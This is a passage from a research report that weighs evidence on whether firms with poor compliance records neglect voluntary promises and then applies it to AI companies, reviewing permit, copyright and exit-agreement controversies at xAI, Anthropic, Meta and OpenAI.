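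In the same data, penalties for safety, environmental and consumer-protection violations did not predict financial misconduct, which seems to contradict Kedia and colleagues. The results may differ because the wage analysis compares a company with itself in other years, while Kedia and colleagues mainly compare different companies. If one company always breaks more rules than another and always has a higher risk of fraud, only a comparison between companies will show it. A government deciding which company to trust needs that comparison, but a board trying to prevent fraud needs to know how violations and fraud are related within a single company over time.

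### Does one small lie make the next one easier?

Psychologists have tested for escalation in experiments. David Welsh and colleagues reported in 2015 that people were more likely to cheat for a large reward if the temptation had grown gradually than if they faced the large reward suddenly. In 2016 Neil Garrett and colleagues asked volunteers to advise a partner on how much money was in a jar of pennies, in a game where exaggerating could earn the adviser money. The exaggerations grew with repetition. Brain scans showed that the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, responded less over time, and larger drops in its response tended to come before larger increases in lying.

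Related research on dishonesty has had serious problems. Dan Ariely, one of Garrett's co-authors, also co-wrote a 2012 paper claiming that people are more honest if they sign a form at the top. The journal retracted it in 2021 because someone had fabricated data in one of its experiments. Ariely has denied fabricating it. In 2018 a group of laboratories repeated another of his well-known experiments, in which recalling the Ten Commandments had reduced cheating, and found no such effect. Neither problem concerns the penny jar experiment, but findings in this field shouldn't carry much weight until independent laboratories have reproduced them.

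Even if both results are right, they involve small sums over about an hour, with no colleagues, regulators or fines. The volunteers also were not caught, and companies that are caught often behave differently.

### Most violators don't repeat the offence

Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues followed American factories for ten years after inspectors cited them for a serious safety violation (*The re-occurrence of violations in occupational safety and health administration inspections*). The study covered 91 common safety standards and 23,499 initial inspections. For the median standard, inspectors found the same violation again in only 4 percent of later inspections.

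That figure understates repeat violations, because many inspections follow up a single complaint and don't cover the rest of the factory. In planned inspections by the right kind of specialist, the median was 7.6 percent. A factory that had two such inspections would have about a 15 percent chance of a second citation for the same fault. The rate was much higher for a few standards. Inspectors cited the general rule on machine guards again in 36 percent of planned safety inspections, although that rule covers many different machines and missing guards are easy to see.

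These results show that most factories fix the specific fault an inspector finds. They don't show that the factories became law-abiding, because Mendeloff and colleagues counted only repeats of the same violation, and a factory that repaired its guards could have started storing chemicals unsafely. Still, they are a reason to look at what a company did after it was caught. Getting the missing permits after paying a fine is a better sign about a startup than continuing to operate without them.

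*Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers* (Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies that tracked corporate offending for at least five years. Many companies offended occasionally, some offended often, and others had no recorded offences. A single violation is therefore weak evidence of whether a company is an occasional or a frequent offender. Kedia and colleagues found the same spread, with repeat offenders having violations in 81 percent of years and sporadic offenders in 10 percent. The link between violations and false accounts was strongest among the repeat offenders.

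For the hypothesis about safety pledges, it matters most whether companies specialize in one kind of violation. A company that breaks only pollution rules may have a narrow problem, such as a lack of expertise in handling waste. There is more reason to worry about a company's other promises if it breaks rules of every kind, because the cause is more likely to lie in its culture or structure. Kluin and colleagues point out that most of the studies examined only one or two types of offence, so they provide little evidence on whether companies specialize.

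### What a violation record really measures

A company's record depends on its size as well as its conduct. Suppose every site has a 2 percent chance of a recorded violation each year. A company with one site then has a 2 percent chance of at least one violation, while a company with 100 equally careful sites has an 87 percent chance (1 − 0.98^100). Kedia and colleagues found that companies with violations were older, larger and more profitable than clean ones. They adjusted for market value, but most of their score ranked companies by the number of violations rather than the rate per worker or site, so their study relies heavily on that adjustment to separate conduct from size.

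Inspections can also make one violation seem to lead to another when a company's behaviour hasn't changed, because inspectors often return to companies where they found serious problems and may find more. In several types of inspection, Mendeloff and colleagues found more repeat violations after large fines, not fewer as they had expected, probably because inspectors looked harder at the faults they had already punished heavily. Repeat citations were 14 percent more common at unionized factories in planned safety inspections, perhaps because workers showed the inspectors around, but 25 percent less common in safety inspections that followed complaints.

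Uneven scrutiny could also explain the link with accounting fraud, if the SEC looked more closely at companies that other agencies had fined. Kedia and colleagues asked a few SEC enforcement officials about this, who said the agency relied mainly on whistleblower tips and not on a database of other agencies' violations. Their answer is evidence against the SEC singling out fined companies, but companies that treat their workers badly may also produce more whistleblowers. Their frauds would then be discovered more often even if they committed no more fraud than other companies.

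Detection also distorts the order in which violations come to light. Raghunandan notes that the federal workplace-safety agency might carry out almost 40,000 investigations a year, compared with around 1,000 by the SEC. Safety inspectors usually need to show only that a workplace is dangerous, whereas a fraud case generally requires proof of intent. So if a company breaks both kinds of law in the same year, the safety violation will almost always surface first. That is useful as an early warning, but it can make two simultaneous problems look like a small one growing into a large one.

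Undetected violations can hide a real link between small violations and later misconduct, as well as create a false one. If inspectors miss most violations, many companies with clean records will have broken rules without being caught, so comparing them with companies that were caught will understate the difference between rule-breakers and rule-followers. The true link could therefore be stronger than the published estimates, by an unknown amount.

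Finally, most of these records don't separate rule-bending from accidents. A safety citation may reflect a worn-out machine guard that nobody had noticed. Raghunandan found that wage violations were a better sign of financial misconduct outside the low-wage industries where such violations are common. He thinks violations in those industries more often reflect sloppiness, while elsewhere they are more likely to be deliberate. If he is right, outsiders should worry more about a few deliberate violations than about many careless ones.

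### From listed companies to startups

Almost all this evidence comes from publicly traded companies, and many of the studies that Kluin and colleagues reviewed used the largest ones, so it applies most directly to companies such as Google and Meta. A young private company may not have five years of history to score, and inspectors may never have visited it. It also doesn't have to publish accounts as publicly traded companies do, so outsiders would have trouble spotting the false accounts that these studies try to predict.

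The evidence on company age is mixed. Kedia and colleagues found that younger listed companies were more likely to publish false accounts, after adjusting for other differences. Kluin and colleagues describe a British study in which companies that were newer at their first environmental offence were more likely to offend again. But they also cite research that found no link between a company's age and financial misconduct after adjusting for the complexity of its structure.

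The link may be stronger in startups. Yost and Yu found that flagged executives did less damage where large investors and financial analysts were watching the company, and a private startup may have few outsiders watching it that closely. A missing permit is also more likely to reflect the founder's own decision in a company of twenty people than in one with hundreds of factories.

However, startups often break different rules from the ones companies in these databases broke, and for different reasons. The databases mostly record violations such as unguarded machines, unpaid overtime and contaminated products. Few people would defend those in public, whereas some founders openly defend running a taxi service without taxi licences. None of these studies isolates that kind of violation, so they can't show whether it predicts worse misconduct.

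## Do firms with poor compliance records keep their voluntary promises?

In the closest existing test, American industrial facilities with poor compliance records were less likely than others to keep a voluntary promise to police themselves. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied facilities subject to the federal Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Their study is much closer to the question about safety pledges than the research on accounting fraud is, because they tested whether lawbreaking predicts a neglected promise rather than another kind of lawbreaking.

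### What the facilities promised

The promise came through the Audit Policy, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched in 1995. A company that finds it has broken an environmental law can report itself within 21 days, fix the problem (usually within 60 days) and take steps to prevent a repeat. In return, the EPA reduces or waives the fine and gives a loose assurance that it won't refer the case for prosecution. The offer doesn't cover violations that did serious harm or that resemble other recent violations at the facility. According to a companion study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008), nearly 3,500 facilities reported themselves between 1997 and 2003. Some reported missing paperwork, and others reported that they lacked pollution controls required by law.

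The EPA cared less about these confessions than about the regular internal audits that facilities committed to when they used the policy. The audits were supposed to catch other problems early, but the EPA couldn't easily see whether anyone carried them out. A facility could therefore confess to one lapse, get its discount and skip the audits.

Short and Toffel judged follow-through on voluntary promises by whether facilities' compliance practices and results improved. Facilities with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to follow through. Facilities did better when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions.

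Those last two findings seem to conflict, since an inspector's visit is also a threat. Short and Toffel explain the difference by arguing that enforcement can either strengthen or undermine an organization's own wish to behave well. A simpler possibility is that a threat draws in companies that would not otherwise have volunteered, and they may lose interest once it passes, while regular inspections give every company a reason to keep going. Under either explanation, a government would do better to inspect every company than to frighten companies into making promises. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace traditional enforcement.

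### Spills fell only where records were clean

In the companion study, Toffel and Short measured the size of the difference by counting abnormal releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from ruptured tanks, because good internal audits should prevent some of them. They compared each facility that reported itself with facilities in the same industry that did not report themselves but had the same numbers of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in the two previous years. The matched sample contained 19,986 facilities, of which 688 had reported themselves.

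A facility has a "poor" record here if it had at least one violation or enforcement action in the year it reported itself or the two years before. The table shows how facilities that reported themselves changed, relative to similar facilities that didn't report themselves.

| Facilities that reported themselves | Abnormal releases | Inspections |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20% fewer | 17% fewer |
| Clean record | 23% fewer | 23% fewer |
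| Poor record | 7% fewer, which could easily be chance | No detectable change |

Facilities had averaged 1.7 abnormal releases a year, so a 20 percent fall meant about one fewer every three years. The promise doesn't seem to have changed much at facilities with poor records. These were compared only with others like them, so the result doesn't just reflect bad facilities staying bad.

The evidence for a gap between the two groups is weaker than the table suggests. If there were no real difference, a gap that large would still appear about 6 percent of the time. Facilities also report their own abnormal releases to the EPA, and some of those with clean records may have become less careful about reporting because they got fewer inspections after confessing. Nothing in the study suggests this happened, but it would produce the same gap.

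A poor record also doesn't necessarily mean a bad attitude. Toffel and Short think a facility's existing skill limits how well it can police itself, so a badly run plant may sincerely promise to audit itself and then do it badly. This differs from the deliberate rule-bending that founders defend.

Regulators disagreed about how to interpret self-reported violations. One EPA inspector said she would be less suspicious of a company that reported itself. Another said he would be more suspicious, because a facility that makes mistakes in one area is probably making them elsewhere. In practice, inspectors reduced their scrutiny only at facilities with clean records, which were also the ones where pollutant releases fell.

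Toffel and Short see a voluntary promise as a signal, which is informative only if insincere companies find it too burdensome to imitate. Admitting to a crime is riskier than signing a code of conduct, so the Audit Policy should have worked better as a signal than most programmes, but companies with poor records used it anyway. Toffel and Short suggest admitting only companies with good records to voluntary programmes, as the federal workplace-safety agency does with one of its own, or making the programmes more burdensome to join.

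### A promise with no penalty

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme shows what can happen when companies can easily make a promise and face no penalty for breaking it. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. The industry's American trade association started Responsible Care in 1989 in response to bad public opinion, according to *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004). The programme's codes of conduct covered pollution prevention, among other things, but in its first decade it had no explicit sanctions for members that ignored them.

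Supporters of such programmes expected members to absorb the codes until cleaner production became normal, while critics expected them to enjoy the good publicity and do little. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested both predictions on the chemical industry, and the results favoured the critics. In a sample of 1,500 companies, members reduced their pollution more slowly than the industry as a whole, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Public pressure and more efficient production were making the whole industry cleaner at the time, so a member could truthfully advertise its membership and its falling emissions while cutting pollution more slowly than companies that had made no such promise.

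Sociologists call this decoupling, which means adopting a policy in public without changing practice inside the organization. It can happen without anyone lying. A chief executive may sign a code and mean it, while the plant managers keep the same budgets and production targets. Decoupling is hard to spot because outsiders can easily see that a firm has joined but not how a plant schedules its maintenance, and because nobody rewrites the promise or announces that it has lapsed.

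Lenox also describes a free-riding problem, which arises because the whole industry suffers when one company fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an industry has 100 companies and that following the code costs each of them $1 million a year. Each company's effort improves the industry's reputation by $2 million in total, shared equally, or $20,000 per company. If every company follows the code, each spends $1 million and gains $2 million. But a single company that quietly stops saves $1 million and loses only $20,000, so without a penalty every company has a reason to stop.

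Dirtier companies may have been more likely to join in the first place. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to account for this in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, a later study of 3,278 chemical plants between 1988 and 2001. They used factors that should affect how much a company pollutes only by affecting whether it joins. In their review, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) list both studies of Responsible Care among those in which a voluntary programme led to worse environmental results, but they also cite five studies that found voluntary programmes quite effective at reducing pollution. Both Responsible Care studies measured pollution, which leaves open whether the programme prevented accidents like the one at Bhopal.

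The trade association replied to the criticism by pointing out that it had replaced its old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme that outsiders verify. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, an article from the Tuck School of Business, King writes that his research with Lenox helped Responsible Care achieve its promise. He thinks effective programmes need impartial checks and some outside pressure, such as campaign groups or the threat of regulation, to discipline members.

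King's advice about threats seems to conflict with Short and Toffel's finding that promises made under an explicit threat fared worse, but the two concern threats at different times. King means pressure on companies that have already joined, while Short and Toffel looked at pressure present when a company made its promise. Threats may work poorly for recruiting members but still help make existing members keep their promises.

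### The Business Roundtable statement

In August 2019 the heads of 181 large American companies signed a statement by the Business Roundtable, a business lobby group. They committed to delivering value to workers, customers, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders, and to protecting the environment. The statement was much vaguer than the Audit Policy and unenforceable, which makes it more like some AI pledges. Two studies of what the signatories did reached nearly opposite conclusions.

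Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023), in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, examined penalties of more than $5,000 from over 50 federal agencies. They compared 141 listed signatories with other listed companies, giving more weight to companies similar to the signatories in size, profitability, growth and other respects. Signatories were 21.2 percentage points more likely to have a violation in a given year. About 54 percent of the weighted sample had a violation, which implies rates of roughly 65 percent for signatories and 44 percent for their peers. The gap was 14.3 points for labour violations and 10.8 for environmental ones.

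Signing did not visibly narrow the gap, which was no smaller in 2020 than in 2018. Raghunandan and Rajgopal also compared 2017–18 with 2020–21 to reduce the influence of the pandemic, and again found no narrowing. Signatories emitted more carbon per dollar of revenue, counting their own emissions and those from the energy they bought.

However, signatories were no more likely than their peers to have the most serious violations, those that led to a major settlement over wages or discrimination, a shareholder class action settlement or an SEC sanction. These cases are rarer, so a modest difference would be harder to detect. Still, the companies that committed ordinary violations more often didn't clearly commit serious ones more often, which fits poorly with the idea that small breaches lead to large ones.

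Dammann and Lawrence (2024), in *CEOs’ Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*, reached a more favourable conclusion using scores from Refinitiv, which rates companies on environmental and social conduct. In 2019, after adjustments for size, debt and profitability, signatories scored about 12 points higher than other American public companies on a 100-point scale for their treatment of workers. They also scored higher on human rights, communities, emissions and resource use, though not reliably on product responsibility. Signing still predicted higher scores two years later in every area where signatories had been ahead.

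Signatories may have behaved better than other firms before they signed, so their better conduct afterward doesn't show that they improved. Dammann and Lawrence tested for improvement between 2019 and 2021 and found it in scores for the treatment of workers and communities, though the result for workers was fragile. They found no reliable improvement on the environment, human rights or products.

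They also looked at whether companies left Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, since a company couldn't easily make that conduct look better than it was. Signatories were 1.8 to 1.9 percentage points more likely to leave. That comparison covered more than 4,000 companies, many of which presumably had no Russian business to leave. Dammann and Lawrence adjusted for size and industry, but if signatories were still more likely to operate in Russia, they would also have been more likely to withdraw, whatever their values.

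The two studies differ more over what to measure than over the facts. Raghunandan and Rajgopal also found that signatories had higher ratings, but they put little weight on this because their earlier work found that such ratings reflect how much a company discloses, not its emissions or how well it obeys the law. The clearest example is emissions, where the same group of companies got better scores while emitting more carbon per dollar. Dammann and Lawrence reply that their argument doesn't depend on whether ratings are accurate, because some investors care about ratings and a signature helps those investors predict them.

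That is a fair defence of the statement as a guide for investors, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a company keeps its promises. Penalties are better evidence of that, because a company can't improve its record by publishing a longer report. But they cover only the violations that agencies detect, and many are small, with the median workplace-safety fine under $10,000. Obeying the law is also only part of what the statement promised, so a company could be fined for an unguarded machine and still treat its suppliers and customers unusually well.

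Neither study quite tests the hypothesis, because both compare signatories with other companies. A test would compare signatories with each other, to see whether those with the worst compliance records in 2018 did least to honour the statement afterwards.

### Who signs, and why

A company's bad record may be the reason it signs a pledge. Raghunandan and Rajgopal suggest that some signatories wanted to draw attention away from their violations, but could not test this. They found that signatories spent 4.4 times as much on lobbying as similar companies, which fits the idea that they were worried about regulators. Signatories that had recently changed their chief executive had no worse records than the others, which counts against another explanation, that new chief executives signed to make amends for their predecessors' conduct.

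Another 59 companies had signed by November 2022, after seeing how the public reacted. The 40 that Raghunandan and Rajgopal could study had about the same compliance records as companies that never signed. The original signatories took a bigger risk, so they probably had stronger reasons to sign, and a poor record may have been one of them. Forty companies are too few to be confident about this.

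Selection of this kind can make a useful pledge look harmful. Suppose 100 companies with poor records each have a 60 percent chance of a violation each year, and 100 with good records each have a 20 percent chance. Sixty of the companies with poor records sign a pledge, but only 20 of those with good records do. If the pledge changes nothing, 50 percent of signatories will have a violation, compared with 33 percent of non-signatories. If the pledge cuts every signatory's risk by a quarter, their rate falls to 37.5 percent, which is still higher than the non-signatories' rate.

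This is why changes after signing are more informative than a simple comparison of signatories with other firms. The Roundtable signatories' records didn't improve relative to their peers', so selection (which firms chose to sign) isn't enough on its own to defend the claim that the statement improved their compliance. Selection could, however, explain why their records looked worse from the start.

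Selection also affects which industries adopt pledges. In a survey of environmental codes, Nash points out that trade associations have imposed them in industries the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy. A pledge may therefore be better evidence of public suspicion than of the industry's good intentions.

The opposite selection is also possible. Dammann and Lawrence argue that a chief executive who doesn't believe in a pledge risks more by signing it, being more likely to break it later and be publicly shamed. Sincere executives should then sign more often. The argument depends on somebody noticing the breach, and few people check whether a company has delivered value to its suppliers.

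### What carries over to AI companies

The finding about inspection probably applies best to AI companies. Facilities kept their promises more often when regulators watched them closely, but many AI pledges date from a time when no inspector routinely checked how companies tested their models. Illinois's yearly audits come closest to that kind of scrutiny. Responsible Care is a warning about what can happen when companies write their own codes and nobody punishes a breach. On this evidence, even an AI company with a spotless record might neglect its pledges.

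It is less clear that a poor compliance record would predict which AI companies break their pledges. The facilities in Short and Toffel's study had broken environmental rules and then promised to look for environmental violations, so the same staff often handled both compliance and the promised searches. At an AI company, different staff probably handle permits and model tests. If the poor compliers broke their promises mainly because they were badly run, the result may not apply at all to a company that has excellent engineers and ignores permits on purpose, but it may apply quite well if they did so because their managers didn't take rules seriously.

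Distinguishing between these explanations took a lot of data even for factories. The average facility had more than one abnormal release a year, yet in a sample of 688 facilities that had reported their own violations, the difference between those with clean and poor records was still only borderline significant. By contrast, only sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments, and a company may have to act on a promise to pause development only once, or never. Nearly all the leading companies signed, so there are few similar non-signatories to compare them with.

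Some AI pledges are more like the factories' duties because outsiders can check whether a company kept them. Examples are promises to publish a safety framework by a certain date or to release test results with each new model. A link with past compliance would be easiest to find in these pledges. It might not extend to the pledges that matter most, because publishing a document takes little effort, and a company could do it on time every year without being any more willing to stop work on a profitable model.

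An AI company usually writes its own safety framework, so it can also weaken a duty before the duty becomes inconvenient. The factories could not do this because the EPA set the terms of its Audit Policy, and a facility that disliked them could only ignore them or stay out. None of these studies measured whether firms abandon pledges by weakening them.

The biggest difference is perhaps how much money a company could lose by keeping its promise. Factories that joined the Audit Policy received lower fines, and an internal audit takes some staff time. An AI company that paused could lose its lead over its competitors. The factories and the Roundtable signatories never had to keep a promise that expensive, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what any company, law-abiding or not, would do if it had to.

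## Which laws and procedures have AI companies bent?

xAI, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google have each done something that fits the definition of rule-bending or comes close to it, even leaving aside breaches of their own safety frameworks. xAI ran dozens of gas turbines without air permits. Anthropic and Meta downloaded millions of pirated books. OpenAI told departing staff they could lose their equity unless they promised never to criticize it, and Google broke commitments it had made to the French competition authority. Courts and regulators have ruled on only some of these episodes, and several are too large to count as minor breaches.

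### xAI's turbines in Memphis

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, is Elon Musk's AI company and became part of SpaceX in early 2026. In June 2024 it began turning a former factory in Memphis, Tennessee, into a data centre called Colossus 1, and brought in gas turbines to power it. It didn't apply for an air permit until January 2025, when it asked to run 15 turbines. According to SELC's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, a timeline by the Southern Environmental Law Center, whose lawyers later sued the company, aerial photographs in April 2025 showed 35 turbines at the site. The mayor of Memphis replied that only 15 were running. Thermal images taken later that month showed more than 30 in operation.

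xAI argued at first that the turbines were temporary and too small to need permits, and the county health department agreed, as Wittenberg (2025), in *Enviros appeal permit for Musk’s xAI turbines*, reported. Officials said an exemption let the turbines run for up to 364 days. An SELC lawyer answered that no such exemption existed for turbines and that more than 364 days had passed anyway, according to Fortune (2025). SELC threatened to sue in June 2025, and xAI then removed the turbines that its permit application didn't cover.

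The county approved the other 15 in July. xAI welcomed the decision and said its emissions controls would make the plant "the lowest emitting of its kind in the country", WREG reported. In December a local air pollution board dismissed the appeals as moot without deciding whether xAI had broken the law during its first year in Memphis, so the violation there remains an allegation.

By then xAI was repeating the approach. In July 2025 Brent Mayo, a senior manager, told the Rotary Club of Memphis how the company would power its second data centre: "we are copying and pasting what we did". Ashforth and Anand describe shortcuts becoming routine in much this way. But Mayo could reasonably say that the local regulator had accepted what he was copying.

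### The same method in Mississippi

For its second data centre, Colossus 2, xAI put the turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, and this time it asked the regulator first. Mayo wrote to the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) on 25 July 2025. MDEQ replied four days later that the turbines wouldn't need permits because they were "mobile" (they sat on trailers) and "temporary" (they would stay for less than 12 months).

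In August 2025 xAI's consultant told MDEQ that the company planned to have 16 turbines. It had 18 by the end of that month and at least 27 by early January 2026, according to court exhibits that Pallone (2026), the senior Democrat on the House energy committee, cited in a letter to Musk. The total was 57 by 9 May, according to the exhibits. By July it had reached 69. Rozier (2026), in *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*, reports that xAI added turbines without telling the state beforehand, and that MDEQ said xAI didn't have to. The consultant did, however, tell MDEQ about nine of them a week before they were due.

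The federal Clean Air Act requires a permit before anyone builds a plant that could emit 250 tons of a regulated pollutant in a year. In its *Complaint* (2026), which began a lawsuit against xAI in April, the NAACP, a civil rights organization, estimated that the first 27 turbines could emit 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides, nearly seven times the threshold. The missing permit would have required the best available pollution controls. According to the NAACP, 13 of the 27 turbines lacked selective catalytic reduction, a system that removes nitrogen oxides from exhaust.

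The company, which has also used the names SpaceXAI and SpaceXSI since the merger, disputes that it is harming local air. It says in its *Greater Memphis Area Site Updates* that it is fitting catalytic systems to all its mobile turbines and that local air quality meets or exceeds federal standards. The NAACP says ozone in the area was already above the federal limit.

xAI's best defence is MDEQ's letter. A company that asks a regulator whether it needs a permit, and gets a written no, isn't obviously bending a rule. That defence became weaker in January 2026, when the EPA stated in a new rule that it treats even portable turbines as stationary sources of pollution. More than half of the 69 turbines arrived after that. In May, while the lawsuit was pending, MDEQ counted 46 turbines at the plant, 19 more than the NAACP had sued over, as described in Gizmodo's *xAI Got Sued Over Its Gas Turbines*.

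The company also sought a permit for a permanent plant with 41 turbines, and MDEQ granted it in March 2026. Roughly 20 turbines were already powering Colossus 2 by then (Wittenberg, 2026, *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*). The company says the application was reviewed for more than seven months, while SELC dates the application to January, less than two months before the approval. In November, the state's permit board upheld its decision after a two-day hearing (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*). The permit doesn't cover the temporary turbines.

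MDEQ also relaxed its own condition for the exemption, which was that each turbine leave within 12 months. In July 2026 it agreed with xAI that all 69 would be gone by July 2027, but it let 13 stay past their original deadline, three of them by up to five months. xAI had asked for more time because its permanent turbines were late. The regulator tolerated rule-bending as much as the company did, which makes it harder to read the turbines as evidence of xAI's character alone.

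xAI tried to have the NAACP's lawsuit dismissed. It argued that the NAACP couldn't sue on behalf of its members and that states have primary responsibility for air quality, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). The US Justice Department backed the company, partly on the ground that the military relies on Grok. The judge, Debra Brown, refused the department's attempt to end the case on 19 October 2026. By 24 October the department had filed a claim against the NAACP itself, asking the court to declare that the government could end the suit, as Moltzen (2026), in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, reported.

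On 30 October Brown rejected xAI's motion and ruled that the turbines weren't exempt as mobile sources. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that she found MDEQ had "fairly notified" xAI of the agency's view, but that the court didn't have to follow that view. The ruling removes xAI's main legal argument, but Brown has not yet decided whether the company is liable.

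The law allows a penalty of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court treated the whole plant as one violation lasting a year, xAI could pay at most about $45 million. If it treated each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation for a full year, the maximum would be about $1.2 billion. In the first four months of 2026, SpaceX agreed to buy about $2.9 billion worth of further turbines and related equipment, according to figures Gizmodo reported from a share-offering document. A $45 million fine would add less than 2 percent to that bill.

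### Building before the permit, and a delayed promise

xAI's clearest procedural violation involves rainwater. Mississippi requires a permit before large construction work begins, because rain can wash debris and chemicals from a building site into streams. Earlier in 2026 xAI's subsidiary applied for permits in Southaven, but at a meeting in July MDEQ realized that the company had already started building on about 30 acres. Inspectors visited the next day. At one site they found that it had taken no steps to protect storm drains, and at another the last permit had expired in 2023.

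MDEQ issued two notices of violation in August 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceXAI Started Southaven Data Center Construction Without Water Permits, Mississippi Alleges* (2026). The company told investors in October that it might have to pay up to $6.1 million, and that it was cooperating and negotiating a settlement. At the maximum penalty of $25,000 a day, that equals 244 days of violations. This time nobody had told xAI that it was exempt, and it presumably knew it needed the permits because it had applied for them. The hypothesis concerns minor breaches of this kind.

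xAI has also put off a voluntary promise in Memphis. In 2024 it committed to building an $80 million plant to recycle wastewater, which would reduce its use of the aquifer that supplies the city's drinking water. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, repeated the promise at the White House in March 2026. A month later the company said it was "prioritizing other more immediate projects", and Musk wrote that Colossus 2 had to be finished and stable first. In June its representatives told Pallone's staff to expect a four-month delay. Two weeks later the mayor said work might not resume until March 2027.

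Pallone is a critic of the company, but Musk's own post supports Pallone's account. The sequence fits the hypothesis, since the company skipped permits to save time and later delayed a promised project for the same reason. However, it has not cancelled the plant, and delaying a water project is weak evidence that a company would break a promise to stop work on a dangerous model.

Senior people at xAI knew about the turbines. Mayo, its vice president of operations, handled the correspondence with MDEQ, and SpaceX told investors about the purchases. Musk and Shotwell have publicly treated fast construction as an achievement. The company has agreed to remove the turbines, but it has not conceded that it needed permits for them.

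### Books from pirate libraries

Anthropic's case is better established, because a judge examined its internal records. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), Judge William Alsup described how Ben Mann, an Anthropic co-founder, downloaded nearly 200,000 pirated books in early 2021 and at least five million more from the pirate site LibGen that June. Anthropic downloaded at least two million more from a second pirate library in 2022. It wanted to train its models on the books, and Alsup found that the company knew they were pirated.

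The company could have bought many of the books, but Alsup wrote that it chose not to, to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a "legal/practice/business slog". Startups that skip permits usually make the same argument.

Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training a model on books was fair use, an exception to copyright that allows some copying without permission. He also accepted Anthropic's scanning of printed books it had bought. But he held that fair use didn't cover downloading pirated copies to build a permanent library, although Anthropic had argued that the downloads were lawful because they served training.

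That left a trial over damages. American law allows between $750 and $150,000 for each infringed work, with the highest sums reserved for wilful infringement. The case came to cover about 480,000 works, so Anthropic faced damages of between $360 million and $72 billion. It settled in September 2025 for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a work, and agreed to destroy the pirated files. The court gave final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). Anthropic said the settlement would resolve the authors' "remaining legacy claims" and emphasized that the judge had found its training lawful.

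It is hard to call downloading seven million pirated books a small breach, though each download may have seemed trivial to the people doing it. Anthropic's leaders knew, since a co-founder did much of the downloading himself. The company changed course in early 2024, before the authors sued. It hired a former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project and began buying printed books on a huge scale, but it kept the pirated copies. The settlement was a real penalty, but it came to less than 1 percent of Anthropic's $183 billion valuation that month.

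Anthropic doesn't fit easily with the view that rule-bending reflects a general indifference to safety. Its founders left OpenAI partly because they wanted to put more weight on safety, and within months one of them was downloading pirated books. They may have seen copyright as a business obstacle and dangerous models as a moral problem. If so, outsiders can infer little from how they treated copyright about how they will handle dangerous models.

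Meta did much the same, and the evidence points to the involvement of more senior people. In unsealed documents from *Kadrey v. Meta*, another copyright case brought by authors, staff discussed whether they could use LibGen to train Meta's Llama models. One engineer wrote in 2023 that "torrenting from a corporate laptop doesn't feel right" (torrenting a file usually means uploading pieces of it to others while downloading it). According to an internal memo, the AI team had approval to use LibGen "after a prior escalation to MZ", apparently meaning Mark Zuckerberg. The memo described LibGen as a dataset "we know to be pirated", and the safeguards it listed included not disclosing that Meta had used it.

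Zuckerberg said in his deposition that he hadn't really heard of LibGen. That is hard to reconcile with the memo, although staff could have escalated a general question about copyright to him without naming the site.

Meta's downloading of the books is well documented, but it argued that training on them was fair use, and in June 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for it on that claim. He stressed that the authors suing Meta had made the wrong arguments, and that he wasn't declaring its conduct lawful in general. He left open whether Meta had illegally distributed books by uploading pieces of them. Meta had already paid $5 billion for breaching a privacy order, so its leaders had more reason than most to ask lawyers before taking a legal risk, and the memo suggests that they did ask and then went ahead.

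### OpenAI's exit agreements and a test in India

OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from criticizing the company for life and from disclosing that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned, which for some was worth millions of dollars. Piper (2024) revealed the terms in the Vox article *ChatGPT Can Talk, but OpenAI Employees Sure Can't*.

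Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied within a day that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He wrote that he was embarrassed and that he hadn't known about the clause but should have. Vox then published company documents that contained the clause and Altman's signature. This doesn't prove that he lied, since executives sign many documents they don't read closely, but other senior managers had signed the exit papers too. OpenAI removed the terms and told most former employees that it wouldn't enforce them.

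The agreements matter here because former employees are one of the few sources outsiders have on whether a company keeps its safety promises. An agreement that silences them makes a broken promise easier to hide, whether or not the company intended that.

In July 2024 whistleblowers alleged in a complaint to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements illegally made staff waive their right to whistleblower awards and get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. SEC rules forbid companies from impeding people who want to report violations of securities law. OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, over exit agreements that made staff give up whistleblower awards, but the fine was $225,000,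 an amount that would be negligible for OpenAI.

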